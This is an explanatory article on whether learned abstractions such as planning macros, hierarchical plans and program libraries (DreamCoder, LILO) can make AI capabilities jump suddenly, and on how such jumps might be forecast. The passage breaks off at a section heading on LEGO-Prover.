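# Can learned abstractions make AI capabilities jump suddenly, and can the jumps be forecast?

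## Search, abstraction and what counts as a jump

On some tasks, an artificial intelligence (AI) system fails nearly every attempt and then, after a little more training or in a larger version, succeeds at most of them. These sudden improvements matter to anyone who must decide in advance what precautions a new system needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, lists the fact that new capabilities "sometimes emerge unpredictably" among the difficulties of managing AI risk.

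One possible explanation for sudden jumps comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that builds programs to find sequences of actions that reach a goal. Giving such a program one well-chosen sequence to reuse can shorten its search for a solution by many orders of magnitude. If neural networks discover similar reusable parts during training, tasks that were infeasible could suddenly become feasible.

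### Problem solving as search

*Depth-First Iterative-Deepening* (Korf, 1985) describes problem solving with a model that goes back to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. A problem has a set of states, a set of actions that each turn one state into another, a starting state, and one or more goal states. Solving the problem means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the start to a goal. For Rubik's Cube, the states are the arrangements of the coloured squares and the actions are twists.

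Two numbers govern how hard this is. The branching factor, b, is the number of choices open at each step, averaged over the problem. The solution length, d, is the number of actions in the shortest solution. A blind search uses no information beyond the starting state, the available actions and a test for the goal. It examines the b states one action away, then the b² states two actions away, and so on, for a total of

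b + b² + b³ + … + b^d.

The last term dominates the sum (it makes up about 90% with ten choices per step), so a system must examine about b^d candidate steps or solutions before it finds one that works. A better search order doesn't reduce this number in the worst case, because a blind program that skips even one of the b^d states at depth d may miss the only solution.

Korf puts the effective branching factor of Rubik's Cube at about 13.5. A blind search for an 11-move solution would therefore cover about 2.7 trillion states, and each further move would multiply that number by 13.5. Korf found solutions of that length on a 1980s computer by searching from the start and the goal simultaneously until the two searches met. This halves the exponent, which reduces the search to a few million states.

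Practical programs also use hints. For the Fifteen Puzzle, a game of sliding numbered tiles around a small board, Korf's program estimated the distance to the goal by adding up how far each tile was from its place. It solved 100 random puzzles, with solutions averaging 53 moves, in a median of 30 minutes each. But with hints of the quality usually available, the work still grows exponentially, because each extra step in the solution multiplies it. Slowing that growth much requires reducing the exponent.

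### Macro-operators and abstractions

A macro-operator, or macro, is a fixed sequence of basic actions that a program stores and uses as one action. In *Macro-Operators*, Korf (1985) traces the idea to a 1968 paper by Saul Amarel. In a recipe, for example, "make a white sauce" stands for melting butter, stirring in flour, adding milk slowly and stirring until the mixture thickens. A cook who knows the sauce can plan a lasagne in a few steps, without considering the alternatives to each basic action.

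*A Heuristic Approach to the Discovery of Macro-operators* (Iba, 1989) describes a program that solved a peg solitaire puzzle. In peg solitaire, a player jumps one peg over another into a hole and removes the jumped peg, until a single peg remains. The puzzle starts with seven pegs, so every solution takes exactly six jumps. Early in its search, the program stored a pair of jumps as a macro that it could apply as a single step. It used the macro twice, so its solution took four steps instead of six.

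The macro adds one more option at every step. Suppose, for simplicity, that the five jumps available at the start stayed available throughout. Without the macro, six steps with five choices each make 15,625 sequences. With it, four steps with six choices each make 1,296, about a twelfth as many. On a puzzle of thirty jumps with the same proportions, the macro would reduce the number of sequences by a factor of about 250,000, because the length is the exponent and the number of choices is only the base. A macro that seldom fits the problem adds the extra choice without shortening the solution.

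Abstraction is a broad term for any reusable unit that lets a system treat many details as one thing, such as a macro, a subroutine in a program, a lemma in a proof, a concept, or a circuit inside a neural network (a group of connected units that together do one job).

### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Training changes the weights to reduce the model's errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers begin with pre-training, in which the model spends weeks or months learning to predict an enormous body of text and other data, and picks up general patterns as it does so. Further training then refines the model. An important part is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's good outputs and penalises its bad ones,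 so that good ones become more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so the reward can depend on correctness alone. Developers have used reinforcement learning heavily for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Researchers can test a series of checkpoints to work out when an ability appeared.

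The comparison with search is close for reinforcement learning. If a task needs twenty correct steps in a row and the model has an even chance at each, about one attempt in a million succeeds, and until one does there is no success to reinforce. An abstraction that turned the twenty steps into five, each still with an even chance, would raise the odds to one in 32. The comparison is looser for pre-training, which adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of text and doesn't enumerate sequences of actions. Showing that planning results carry over to pre-training therefore takes evidence beyond the analogy.

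### Three meanings of "jump"

Researchers usually discuss sudden gains as "emergent abilities", and the common definitions combine two separate properties, sharpness and unpredictability. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, quote the most widely used definition, from Jason Wei and colleagues. It requires that smaller models lack the ability, that larger ones have it, and that extrapolation from the smaller models would not have predicted it. One of the definitions listed in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) also puts both properties in a single phrase. A change in the overall pace of progress is different from either property.

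A sharp gain is a rise from near failure to near success over a short stretch of training, scale or time. Deep Ganguli and colleagues reported a much-cited example, which Berti and colleagues repeat. A model with 6 billion parameters (roughly, weights) got 1% of three-digit additions right, a model with 13 billion got 8%, and a model with 175 billion got 80%. But the last model is about 13 times the size of the second, and the figures include no models in between, so they don't show how suddenly accuracy rose.

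An unforeseen gain is one that forecasts did not predict, whether or not it was sharp. Whether a gain is unforeseen therefore depends on the forecasters as well as the system. The same curve can surprise an outsider but not an engineer who watched the small-scale trials, so a claim that nobody saw a gain coming is only as reliable as the forecasts on record.

A trend break is a lasting departure of an overall measure of progress from its earlier rate. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research project AI Impacts, measures sudden departures of this kind by how many years the same progress would have taken at the old rate. By this measure, computer chess jumped ahead by a little over five years in 2007. AI Impacts excludes measures that merely go from zero to something, as every new measure does once. An example is the number of scooters of a particular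 brand on the day the first one is built. A model's first success at some narrow task is often a gain of this kind, and it is weak evidence about the pace of AI as a whole.

The clearest recent trend break came with reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted rival curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted later data. On three measures, the best-performing curve had a one-off step up for reasoning models, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of other models. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but a break would have been hard to detect because there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that sped up lean towards mathematics and programming, where computers can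 check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply, so the break may not extend to AI capabilities in general.

Each kind of jump can occur without the others. Gu and colleagues, as summarised by Berti and colleagues, trained models on web text mixed with a small share of made-up biographies. The models memorised essentially none of the biographical facts until that share passed a critical level, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. This gain is sharp, but researchers can predict roughly where the threshold will lie, because the frequency at which a model begins to acquire a fact falls with model size along a simple power law. A sharp gain can also occur without disturbing any overall trend. In Ganguli and colleagues' data, the average prediction error fell smoothly with scale while the addition score rose sharply.

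Gradual gains can also be hard to predict. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang analysed two snapshots of a public leaderboard, one with 1,186 models and one with 4,569. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition with model size, but further gains became unpredictable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier tests and 84 billion on the harder ones.

A trend can also break without any single large jump. On Epoch AI's overall capability index, the best model of June 2024 scored 130. Non-reasoning models were gaining about 6 points a year, which would have put the record near 142 two years later. The record actually reached 162.5, through thirteen releases that each raised it by no more than seven points. The largest step came with the first reasoning models in September 2024 and equaled about one year of progress at the earlier rate, whereas AI Impacts claims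 only that jumps of more than about ten years are rare. People inside a lab could have expected such a break in the trend if they had tried the new training method on small models first.

### Three ways to draw the curve

Whether a gain looks sharp depends on what runs along the bottom of the graph.

Jumps over training time are found by testing one model at successive checkpoints. Berti and colleagues report that Elhady and colleagues gave an existing model further training in Basque. When a fifth of the text was English, accuracy on test questions rose eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000. Accuracy showed no such rise when all the text was Basque, although the two versions predicted Basque text almost equally well. Testing only the finished models would have shown the difference in accuracy but not when it emerged. Grokking, a long plateau followed by a sudden rise to near-perfect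 performance, also occurs over training time.

Comparisons across model scale use separate models of different sizes. In the addition example, the gap between 8% and 80% separates different networks, each with its own training history, and the large one may have learned addition slowly.

Plotting capabilities against calendar time compares releases, which are what the public sees. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 129 on Epoch AI's index, and o1-preview, which OpenAI announced five weeks later, scored 136. The five weeks between announcements don't show how long the ability took to form, because the development work happened out of public view and may have been quite gradual.

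Performance over the course of training is the most relevant evidence on whether a network suddenly discovers a reusable part. A jump between model sizes or releases could reflect such a discovery, but it could also reflect slow learning that nobody measured.

### The hypothesis in three premises

The proposal that learned abstractions make abilities jump comes apart into three claims:

1. A new abstraction can cut search cost greatly.
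2. Learned systems discover such abstractions.
3. The discovery is abrupt enough to show up as a gain in ability.

To test the claim that an abstraction reduces search, researchers can run the same solver on the same problems with and without it and compare how many candidates the solver examines. The claim fails wherever the abstraction adds enough extra choices to cancel the reduction.

Discovery is harder to establish, because a high score does not show how a network reached it. Berti and colleagues, following David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, ask for evidence that the network contains a compact mechanism that tracks the ability, and that interfering with that mechanism changes the network's behaviour. Most of the 137 emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued have never been tested this way. Under the present hypothesis, the mechanism must also be reusable,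 because a circuit that serves only one task is barely an abstraction.

The third claim, abruptness, requires the part to form over a short stretch of training and the score to rise when it does. A network that formed dozens of small abstractions at different times would satisfy the first two claims and still improve smoothly. A score can also jump without any new abstraction, for example when the marking scheme gives no credit for nearly right answers, so a steep curve alone is weak evidence of one. Even if all three claims hold, they produce a sharp gain only on tasks that need the new part. A trend break would require the part to serve a great many tasks at once.

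Whether anyone can forecast the gain is a separate question. An abrupt discovery may be predictable, as Gu and colleagues' thresholds are, and a slow improvement may surprise everyone because nobody was measuring it. Forecasting depends largely on whether something measurable changes inside the system, or in its simpler skills, before the ability appears, and on how long before.

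## How macros and abstraction levels change search cost

In planning, the effect of an abstraction on the amount of search is easy to measure. In an extreme case, Korf's Macro Problem Solver learns a set of macros for a puzzle and then solves the puzzle from any starting position without searching.

### Subgoals that come undone

Rubik's Cube has about 4 × 10^19 states. Korf calculated that a computer making a million twists a second would need an average of 700,000 years to solve it by blind search. The usual approach to a problem this large is to break it into subgoals, such as putting each piece of the cube in its place, and achieve them one at a time. The General Problem Solver, an early program by Newell and Simon, worked this way. It needed the subgoals in an order that never forced it to undo one to achieve a later one.

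The cube has no useful order of that kind, because the twists that bring a new piece into place also disturb pieces already in place. Every published solution Korf knew of temporarily breaks up finished work and then restores it.

Rough estimates of the distance to the goal don't help much either. Korf tested four of them on the 2 × 2 × 2 cube, which has only 3,674,160 states, few enough for a computer to find each one's true distance from the goal. The average is 8.76 moves. The simplest estimate counted the pieces in their correct places, and the most elaborate added up the moves each piece would need on its own. For any given score, the average distance of the states with that score was generally within 10% of 8.76 moves. The states that looked closest to completion were further from the goal than the average state.

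### The macro table

Korf used macros that each put one more piece in its goal position. A macro disturbs pieces the program has already placed, but it puts them all back by its last move.

The Eight Puzzle, a three-by-three version of the Fifteen Puzzle with eight tiles and a blank space, is small enough to show the method in full. The program stores its macros in a table with a column for the blank and each tile, in the order the program places them, and a row for each position they might be in. Suppose that the blank, tile 1 and tile 2 are in their goal positions, and tile 3 is in position 6. The program looks in the column for tile 3 and the row for position 6, finds a sequence of 12 moves and carries it out. Afterward the blank and the first three tiles are all in their goal positions, wherever the remaining tiles are. The program then looks up tile 4. It never compares options, so no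 search takes place.

The table can be small because its size is a sum, while the number of states is a product. The blank can start in any of nine positions. Once it is home, tile 1 can be in eight positions, then tile 2 in seven, and so on down to three for tile 6, after which the last two tiles must already be in place. Adding these numbers gives 42 entries. Seven of them are empty because the tile is already home, which leaves 35 macros. Multiplying the same numbers gives 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 181,440 states. More generally, a puzzle with n parts that can each take k values has k^n states but needs no more than k × n macros. For the full Rubik's Cube, 238 macros cover all 4 × 10^19 states.

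This saving depends on a property of the problem that Korf calls operator decomposability. The effect of an action on one part must depend only on that part, or on that part and the ones placed before it. A twist of the cube moves a piece from one place to another regardless of where the other pieces are, so the program can place the pieces in any order. In the Eight Puzzle, a tile can move only into the blank, so the program has to place the blank first.

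Whether the method works also depends on how the problem is described. A programmer could just as naturally describe the Eight Puzzle by listing which tile is in each position on the board, but then no order satisfies the condition and the method fails. For learned systems, this means that a reusable part may be available under one internal description of a task but not under another.

The macros also make solutions longer. In the Fifteen Puzzle, solutions from the macro table average 139 moves, compared with 53 for Korf's search program. For Rubik's Cube, the macro solutions average 86 moves, which is still fewer than the 125 Korf found in an informal survey of ten people who could solve the cube.

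### What the macros cost to learn

The program can fill every column of the macro table with a single search outwards from the solved puzzle. This matters because the table would be little use if filling it took as long as the searches it replaces. The program tries sequences of moves, shortest first, and checks which pieces each sequence leaves in place. A sequence that leaves the first five pieces in place but moves the sixth belongs in the sixth piece's column, and the effect of its reverse on that piece determines the row.

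For larger puzzles, the program uses a shortcut that halves the depth of the search. It looks for two short sequences that move the first few pieces in the same way. Running one forwards and then the other backwards returns those pieces to where they started, and the combined sequence is a new macro. On Rubik's Cube, this method found all but seven of the 238 macros. Memory limits kept it from finding the last seven, so the program built them by joining macros it already had. Most of the seven were 14 moves long, although 12-move versions exist. The whole run took less than 15 minutes on a minicomputer of the time.

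Korf also proved that learning all the macros for a puzzle takes about as long as solving it once, from a single starting position, without macros. The widest gap between one subgoal and the next determines both times. Korf compares this to crossing a stream on stepping stones, where the difficulty depends on the distance between the stones, not the width of the stream.

Korf's proof compares the macro program with a solver that has no macros but has the same subgoals in the same order and can also search from both ends at once. The saving from 700,000 years to 15 minutes comes largely from the subgoals, so it does not measure the benefit of the macros. The macros themselves begin to save time with the second puzzle, because a solver without them must search again for every new starting position, while the macro program has already done its search and only looks up the answers. An abstraction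 of this kind makes a whole family of tasks faster to solve at once, including tasks the learner has never tried.

### Several levels of abstraction

A planner can also solve a simplified version of the whole problem first, then fill in the details. Someone planning a long journey might choose the cities first, then the trains between them, then how to get to each station. Knoblock (1991), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving*, showed that planning through a hierarchy of levels of detail can reduce search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution. Montgomery and Durfee (1993), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, set out the derivation and credit the result to both Knoblock and a 1987 analysis by Korf.

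If a problem's shortest solution has n steps and each step has b choices, blind search examines about b^n sequences. A planner can instead find a rough plan of k steps first, which leaves k gaps to fill. If each gap takes k detailed steps, so that k × k = n, the planner solves k + 1 problems of length k and examines (k + 1) × b^k sequences in total. With 16 steps and ten choices per step at each level, the number of sequences falls from 10^16 to 50,000.

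Adding more levels reduces the search cost further. If every step of a plan expands into two steps at the level below, the planner reaches a 16-step solution by solving one two-step problem, then two, then four, then eight. Each of these 15 small problems has a search cost of 100, for a total of 1,500. A 32-step solution requires 31 small problems, for a total of 3,100. Doubling the solution length roughly doubles the search cost, whereas it would square the search cost of blind search.

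The derivation holds only under ideal conditions, which Montgomery and Durfee quote from Knoblock:

- The number of levels grows with the problem, as the logarithm of the solution's length.
- Each level shortens the problem by the same ratio.
- All the subproblems are the same size. Otherwise the largest one dominates the cost.
- The final solution is the shortest one, or at least no more than a fixed multiple of its length.
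- The planner never has to revise a rough plan, or one subproblem because of another. Every rough plan must therefore have a workable detailed version.

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle meets all of these conditions. It consists of discs of different sizes on three pegs, and the player moves one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Ignoring the smallest disc gives a simpler version of the puzzle, and repeating this step eventually leaves a puzzle with one disc. In Montgomery and Durfee's experiments, solution time grew exponentially without abstraction, but with abstraction it grew in proportion to the number of moves in the solution. When the researchers simulated many processors solving the subproblems in parallel, the time grew only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

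A cost that is linear in solution length still grows exponentially with the number of discs. Moving a full stack of n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles both the length of the solution and the cost.

Outside such tidy puzzles, the benefit varies. Montgomery and Durfee also tested a delivery task in which robots had to avoid colliding, and organised them into teams whose leaders negotiated with one another. The teams helped even though the task broke several of the conditions, but they only added overhead when the researchers relaxed the conditions further. The reduction in search also depends on the method the planner would otherwise use. Knoblock (1990), in *Abstracting the Tower of Hanoi*, found an exponential reduction for breadth-first search, which covers the entire space level by level. The reduction was smaller for depth-first search, which follows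 one path at a time and may reach a solution after exploring only part of the space.

Dead ends can quickly cancel out the reduction in search. If a rough plan has ten gaps and each has an even chance of being impossible to fill, only about one such plan in a thousand will work. In *The Downward Refinement Property*, Bacchus and Yang analysed the condition that rules out these dead ends and used the analysis to design Highpoint, a program that builds hierarchies automatically. Its hierarchies outperformed those of Alpine, an earlier program by Knoblock.

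A hierarchy can also lead to solutions that are far too long. Knoblock demonstrated exponential speed-ups in certain cases with automatically built hierarchies. But Christer Bäckström and Peter Jonsson showed in 1995 that the same method can produce solutions exponentially longer than the best ones, as *Abstracting Abstraction in Search with Applications to Planning* recounts. Inefficiencies can compound from level to level. If each of ten levels makes the plan twice as long as necessary, the final plan is about a thousand times too long, and writing it out may take more time than the hierarchy saved in search.

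### How a falling cost becomes a sudden success

Korf's table removes search because it contains a macro for every situation. Most planners have only some of the macros they could use. STRIPS, a planner for robots and the first program to implement macros, took them from the solutions of earlier problems. Korf observes that these macros reduce the search on later problems but don't eliminate it.

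A small calculation shows how partial coverage affects search cost. Suppose a problem has ten choices per step and its shortest solution takes 12 steps, so a blind search examines about 10^12 sequences. Adding ten macros, each four steps long, raises the number of choices per step to 20. The solution has three parts of four steps each, and macros may match all, some or none of them. Each match replaces four steps with one.

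| Parts that macros cover | Steps in the solution | Sequences to examine | Time at a million per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 4 × 10^15 | 130 years |
| One | 9 | 5 × 10^11 | 6 days |
| Two | 6 | 6 × 10^7 | 1 minute |
| All three | 3 | 8,000 | less than a hundredth of a second |

Each additional part covered divides the cost by 8,000, so the cost falls in even steps on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the program has a budget of 10^9 sequences, or about 17 minutes. It fails with no parts or one part covered. With two covered, it succeeds after using at most a fifteenth of its budget, so covering the third doesn't change the outcome. Someone who recorded only success or failure would see a sharp gain at the second part, even though the cost was falling steadily.

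The first match would encourage this second observer only slightly. It brings the search cost to about half of what blind search needs without macros, because the three steps saved barely make up for the ten extra choices at every remaining step. A learner that judged its macros at this stage might reasonably discard them.

The threshold also appears if the program learns only the three macros it needs, one at a time, rather than all ten together. The search cost falls from 10^12 to 11^9, or about 2.4 billion, then to 12^6, or about 3 million, and finally to 13^3, or 2,197. As before, the program first succeeds with the second macro. Here, though, the first macro cuts the search cost more than 400-fold, so anyone measuring that cost would have a clear warning while the program was still failing the task.

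Reaching the same point through faster computers alone would take much longer. With ten choices per step, a search budget of 10^9 is enough for nine-step problems, but a 12-step problem requires a thousand times as much. Someone forecasting only from the growth of computing power would therefore expect success to come long after two well-chosen macros had made it possible.

How sharp the gain looks depends on the test. If its problems vary in length or need different macros, they come within the search budget at different times and the average score rises gradually. The average rises sharply only if many of the problems depend on the same macros and exceed the budget by similar amounts.

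A program that doesn't search at all can improve suddenly for a related reason. For example, a program might gradually fill in a macro table with 20 columns and solve a starting position only if it has the right entry in all 20. With 80% of the entries in each column, it solves about 1% of positions. With 95% it solves 36%, and with 99% it solves 82%. The table fills steadily, but most of the improvement comes from the last few entries.

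### When macros slow a search down

If none of the ten macros in the example fits the problem, the search takes about 4,000 times as many sequences as it would without them. To break even, the macros must shorten the solution from 12 steps to about 9.2. A larger library must shorten it more. With 90 macros, the program has 100 choices per step and breaks even only when the solution shrinks to six steps. Covering two of the three parts shortens it to exactly six, so the search still takes 10^12 sequences and the program with a budget of 10^9 fails. Because of the 80 superfluous macros, the program first succeeds when macros cover all three parts instead of two.

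Learned knowledge is worth keeping only if it saves more effort than the program spends on storing and consulting it. Planning researchers call this the utility problem, a term associated with Steven Minton's work in the 1980s. According to the review *Reformulation Techniques for Automated Planning* (Alarnaouti, Baryannis and Vallati, 2023), Minton's program MORRIS stored only sequences that appeared often in plans and others that looked useful although the planner would have given them low priority. The review adds that a macro often has many more concrete versions than a basic action, and these can slow the planner down and take up memory.

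A macro usually mentions more objects than a single action does, so the number of concrete versions grows quickly. In a world with ten trucks and ten places, an action that involves one truck and one place has 100 concrete versions. A macro that involves two of each has up to 10,000. Many planners list all the versions before they begin to search.

*Macro-FF* (Botea, Enzenberger and colleagues, 2011) describes a planner that had to deal with these costs. It extends FF, a leading planner of the early 2000s, with two ways of learning macros from a few training problems. The first looks for permanently connected objects, such as a robotic rover and the camera mounted on it, and builds short sequences of actions around each group. It filters these sequences by general rules, then by how well they perform on the training problems, and adds the remaining ones to the list of ordinary actions. The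 second extracts macros from the solutions to the training problems, and a modified planner handles them separately from ordinary actions.

Botea (2005), in *Evaluating our Abstraction Techniques*, compared the two methods with a version of the planner that had no macros, using three sets of problems from international planning competitions. In Rovers, vehicles collect samples and pictures. Depots combines transporting crates with stacking them. Satellite was the largest set, with 36 problems. The table gives the planner's average time per evaluated state, relative to the version without macros, and the growth in the number of concrete actions.

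| Domain | Problems | Time per state, macros added as ordinary actions | Time per state, macros kept separate | Growth in concrete actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rovers | 20 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Depots | 22 | 6.06 | 1.04 | 3.20 |
| Satellite | 36 | 7.70 | 1.11 | 6.03 |

In Satellite, macros added as ordinary actions had to cut the number of states by a factor of nearly eight to break even on time. The increase in time per state varied widely between problems, from almost nothing to a factor of 14. Most of it came from estimating the distance from each state to the goal. FF does this by solving an easier version of the problem, which takes longer when there are more concrete actions to consider. In Rovers, the number of actions hardly changed, and each state took slightly less time than before because a shorter search left the planner with shorter lists to maintain.

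Despite these costs, macros improved overall performance in all three domains. The two methods did about equally well in Rovers. In Depots, adding the macros as ordinary actions reduced the number of states more, but its lead in computing time was smaller because each state took six times as long. Combining the two methods worked best in both domains, though only slightly so in Rovers. The plans were about as long as the original planner's. Macro-FF later took first place in three of the seven domains it entered at the fourth International Planning Competition.

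In Satellite, when macros were included among the ordinary actions, the planner failed on three of the 36 problems because it ran out of memory while preparing the list of concrete actions, before the search began. The search itself might have been shorter with macros. Under a fixed budget, an abstraction's overhead can therefore cause a sudden loss of ability, just as its savings can cause a sudden gain.

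### Learning only the macros that are needed

A program can limit these costs by storing a macro only where ordinary actions fail. This approach has worked well on sliding-tile puzzles of any size N × N. The program keeps a rough estimate of its distance from the goal and takes any move that improves the estimate. When no single move does, it searches for a sequence that leads to a better state and stores that sequence as a macro. It practises on 3 × 3 puzzles first and moves to a larger size when it stops finding new macros.

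A small set of macros, none longer than 18 moves, is enough for puzzles of every size. A program that tries each basic move and each macro in turn will solve any solvable N × N puzzle after trying at most 288N³ − 301N² moves, or 28,475 for a 5 × 5 puzzle.

Without macros, the program would have to search up to 18 moves deep wherever it got stuck. The limit on its work would still grow with the cube of N, so the macros make no difference by the usual measure of efficiency, which is how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. But the limit would be about 477 million times higher without them. For the 5 × 5 puzzle, that would turn a trivial calculation into one of up to roughly 14 trillion moves, which few computers of the 1990s could have finished.

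The estimate of progress determines whether this learning succeeds. An estimate that prioritizes placing the tiles in a fixed order works, because the obstacles stay the same size as the puzzle grows. Learning is much harder with another plausible estimate, the sum of every tile's distance from home, which Korf's search program used for the Fifteen Puzzle. With this estimate, the obstacles become larger in larger puzzles, so macros from small puzzles no longer suffice, and the macro-learning program has great difficulty even on the Fifteen Puzzle. Useful macros exist in both cases, but the program finds them only when its estimate makes it get stuck in the right places.

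### Macros built from other macros

A macro can contain other macros, so a short description can represent a very long plan. In the Towers of Hanoi, moving 30 discs to another peg takes 2^30 − 1 moves, which is more than a billion. The solution has three stages: move the top 29 discs out of the way, move the largest disc, and move the 29 discs back on top of it. A macro for moving 29 discs reduces the first and last stages to one step each, and it can be built in the same way from macros for 28 discs, and so on down to one. Six macros are enough for each number of discs, one for each combination of starting and finishing peg, so 180 macros of at most three steps each can describe the whole plan.

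Anders Jonsson (not the Jonsson who worked with Bäckström) turned this idea into a general algorithm in *The Role of Macros in Tractable Planning* (2014). The algorithm first maps which parts of a problem depend on which others. It starts with the parts that depend on nothing else, works out every change to them that a later action might require, and stores the shortest way of making each change as a macro. At the next level up, it uses these macros as ordinary actions and leaves out the details beneath them. It repeats this process until it reaches the goal.

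Jonsson proved that, for several classes of problem, the algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the problem's size, even when the shortest plan is exponentially long. The algorithm never writes out the same sequence twice, so its running time need not be proportional to the plan's length. This goes beyond Knoblock's linear result, where an extra disc still doubled the work. The macros can also carry over between problems, so a planner that has solved the puzzle with 29 discs can immediately use those macros on the puzzle with 30.

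The guarantee requires that the dependencies between the parts form no loops and that, once redundant links are removed, they form a tree in which every link leads towards a single root. Jonsson extended the method to some problems that don't meet these conditions, including cases where the planner can always reverse its changes. Even when a problem does meet the conditions, the cost can grow exponentially in the worst case, because the algorithm may have to track too many combinations.

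Nested macros cannot remove the limits altogether, however cleverly they are used. Bäckström and Jonsson proved that the compact descriptions of plans available for restricted classes of problem do not extend to planning in general. Some problems have only exponentially long plans, and these plans contain too little repetition for any library of macros to compress them.

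## Libraries of programs, lemmas and skills

A function in a program is more flexible than a planner's macro because it accepts different inputs. Several AI systems build libraries of functions, lemmas or trained skills while they solve tasks, which makes them a direct test of whether learned systems discover useful abstractions by themselves.

### How DreamCoder builds its library

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *DreamCoder*, describe a system that learns to write short programs. It starts with a basic programming language and typically 100 to 200 tasks, each consisting of a few examples. One task might show that [1 2 3] becomes [2 4 6] and [4 3 4] becomes [8 6 8], and the system must write a program that doubles every number in a list. It works in rounds of three steps:

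1. **Solve.** The system takes a random batch of tasks and tries out candidate programs, the most promising first, until it runs out of time.
2. **Compress.** It looks for code that its solutions have in common and stores that code as a new function if doing so makes the library and the solutions shorter overall.
3. **Train a guide.** A neural network learns to predict from a task's examples which functions the solution will need. A few hundred tasks are too few to train it, so the system also invents practice tasks by running random programs built from its library.

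The second step is difficult because two programs can share an idea without sharing any obvious text. A program that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts one from every number may each have its own loop. Both can be rewritten to use a shared function, which programmers call "map", that applies a small operation to each item in a list. Each program has about 10^14 possible rewritings. Listing them one by one would take centuries, so DreamCoder stores them in a compact form that it can compute in minutes.

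In a footnote to an earlier version of the paper, posted in 2020, Ellis, Wong and colleagues estimate the difficulty of the search as roughly breadth to the power of depth. This is the b^d formula for blind search, with functions in place of actions, so a growing library increases b and creates the utility problem. The guide compensates by steering the search away from unlikely options.

DreamCoder's best-known result is a program that sorts a list of numbers. The system first learned a function that filters a list, then used it to build one that finds the largest number, and used that to build one that finds the nth largest. The sorting program takes the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. After six rounds, DreamCoder found this program in less than ten minutes. The program contains five function calls. In the starting language it would contain 32, and a brute-force search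 would take more than 10^72 years to find it.

That comparison overstates what the library contributed. The ten-minute search also used the guide, and a shorter sorting program may exist in the starting language, since the 32 calls come from expanding one particular solution. Ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system and measure the loss, provide better evidence. DreamCoder solved nearly 100% of new picture-drawing and block-tower tasks, but never more than 60% when either the library or the guide was removed. On 108 text-editing problems with a ten-minute limit, it solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards.

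The quality of the compression matters more in some areas than in others. DreamCoder learned an average of 84% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical data, and an earlier system with a simpler way of extracting functions learned 81%. The difference was larger on 20 introductory programming tasks, where the systems started from a very small language. DreamCoder solved all 20 with a library of 11 functions, while the earlier system built 14 less general functions and failed on the harder tasks.

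It is less clear whether the number of solved tasks rises smoothly or in steps. Ellis and colleagues describe the system's knowledge as growing gradually. But their performance curves average five runs, each with its own random batches of tasks, so a step that occurred in a different round of each run would look like a gradual rise. As with macros, the overall curve is steep only if many unsolved tasks needed the same function.

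DreamCoder also needs a suitable range of tasks. It can extract functions only from problems it has already solved, so the easy problems must contain parts that the hard ones need. Ellis and colleagues warn that mixing easy list problems with hard graph problems would not work. As with Korf's stepping stones, the widest gap between one task and the next matters most.

### A stepping stone from a language model

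DreamCoder spends much of its time discovering concepts that programmers already know. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to supply them. The model reads an English description of each task and writes candidate programs. A conventional search, similar to DreamCoder's, looks for more solutions, and a compression program extracts code shared by the solutions into new functions. The language model then names and briefly explains each function.

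In one set of tasks, the system edits words according to rules, some of which involve vowels. The starting language includes the individual letters but has no term for a vowel. A blind search would have to consider 26^5, or about 12 million, combinations of five letters for each way of writing the rest of the program. The language model wrote "a, e, i, o or u". The compression step found this expression in several solutions and stored it, which reduced the 12 million combinations to a single choice. The system then defined a consonant as anything other than a vowel and used that definition in a function that replaces a consonant at the beginning of a word.

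Grand and colleagues tested the system with different parts removed. The table gives the percentage of new tasks solved, averaged over three runs. The scene tasks are questions about pictures of simple objects.

| System | Editing words | Scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 76 | 89 | 32 |
| Language model with unnamed library functions | 53 | 86 | 21 |
| Language model with named library functions | 63 | 88 | 21 |
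| Language model and conventional search, no library | 77 | 96 | 38 |
| Full system | 77 | 97 | 49 |

Without conventional search, the language model performed worse with the library than without it. Labels such as "fn_42" made the functions harder for it to use, and replacing them with clear names recovered only part of the loss. With search added, the library made almost no difference on tasks that involved editing words or scenes. It seems to have helped with drawing, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because the full system's results varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 22 points).

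The same libraries were far more useful to a solver without a language model. Grand and colleagues froze each finished library and ran a conventional search with it for a fixed time. Compared with the starting language, LILO's library raised the share of tasks solved from 22% to 64% for word editing, from 29% to 93% for scenes, and from 1% to 41% for drawing. The value of an abstraction therefore depends on the solver. "Vowel" saves a conventional search a great deal of work, but a language model that learned the concept from ordinary text gains little from finding it in a library.

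### LEGO-Prover's unused lemmas

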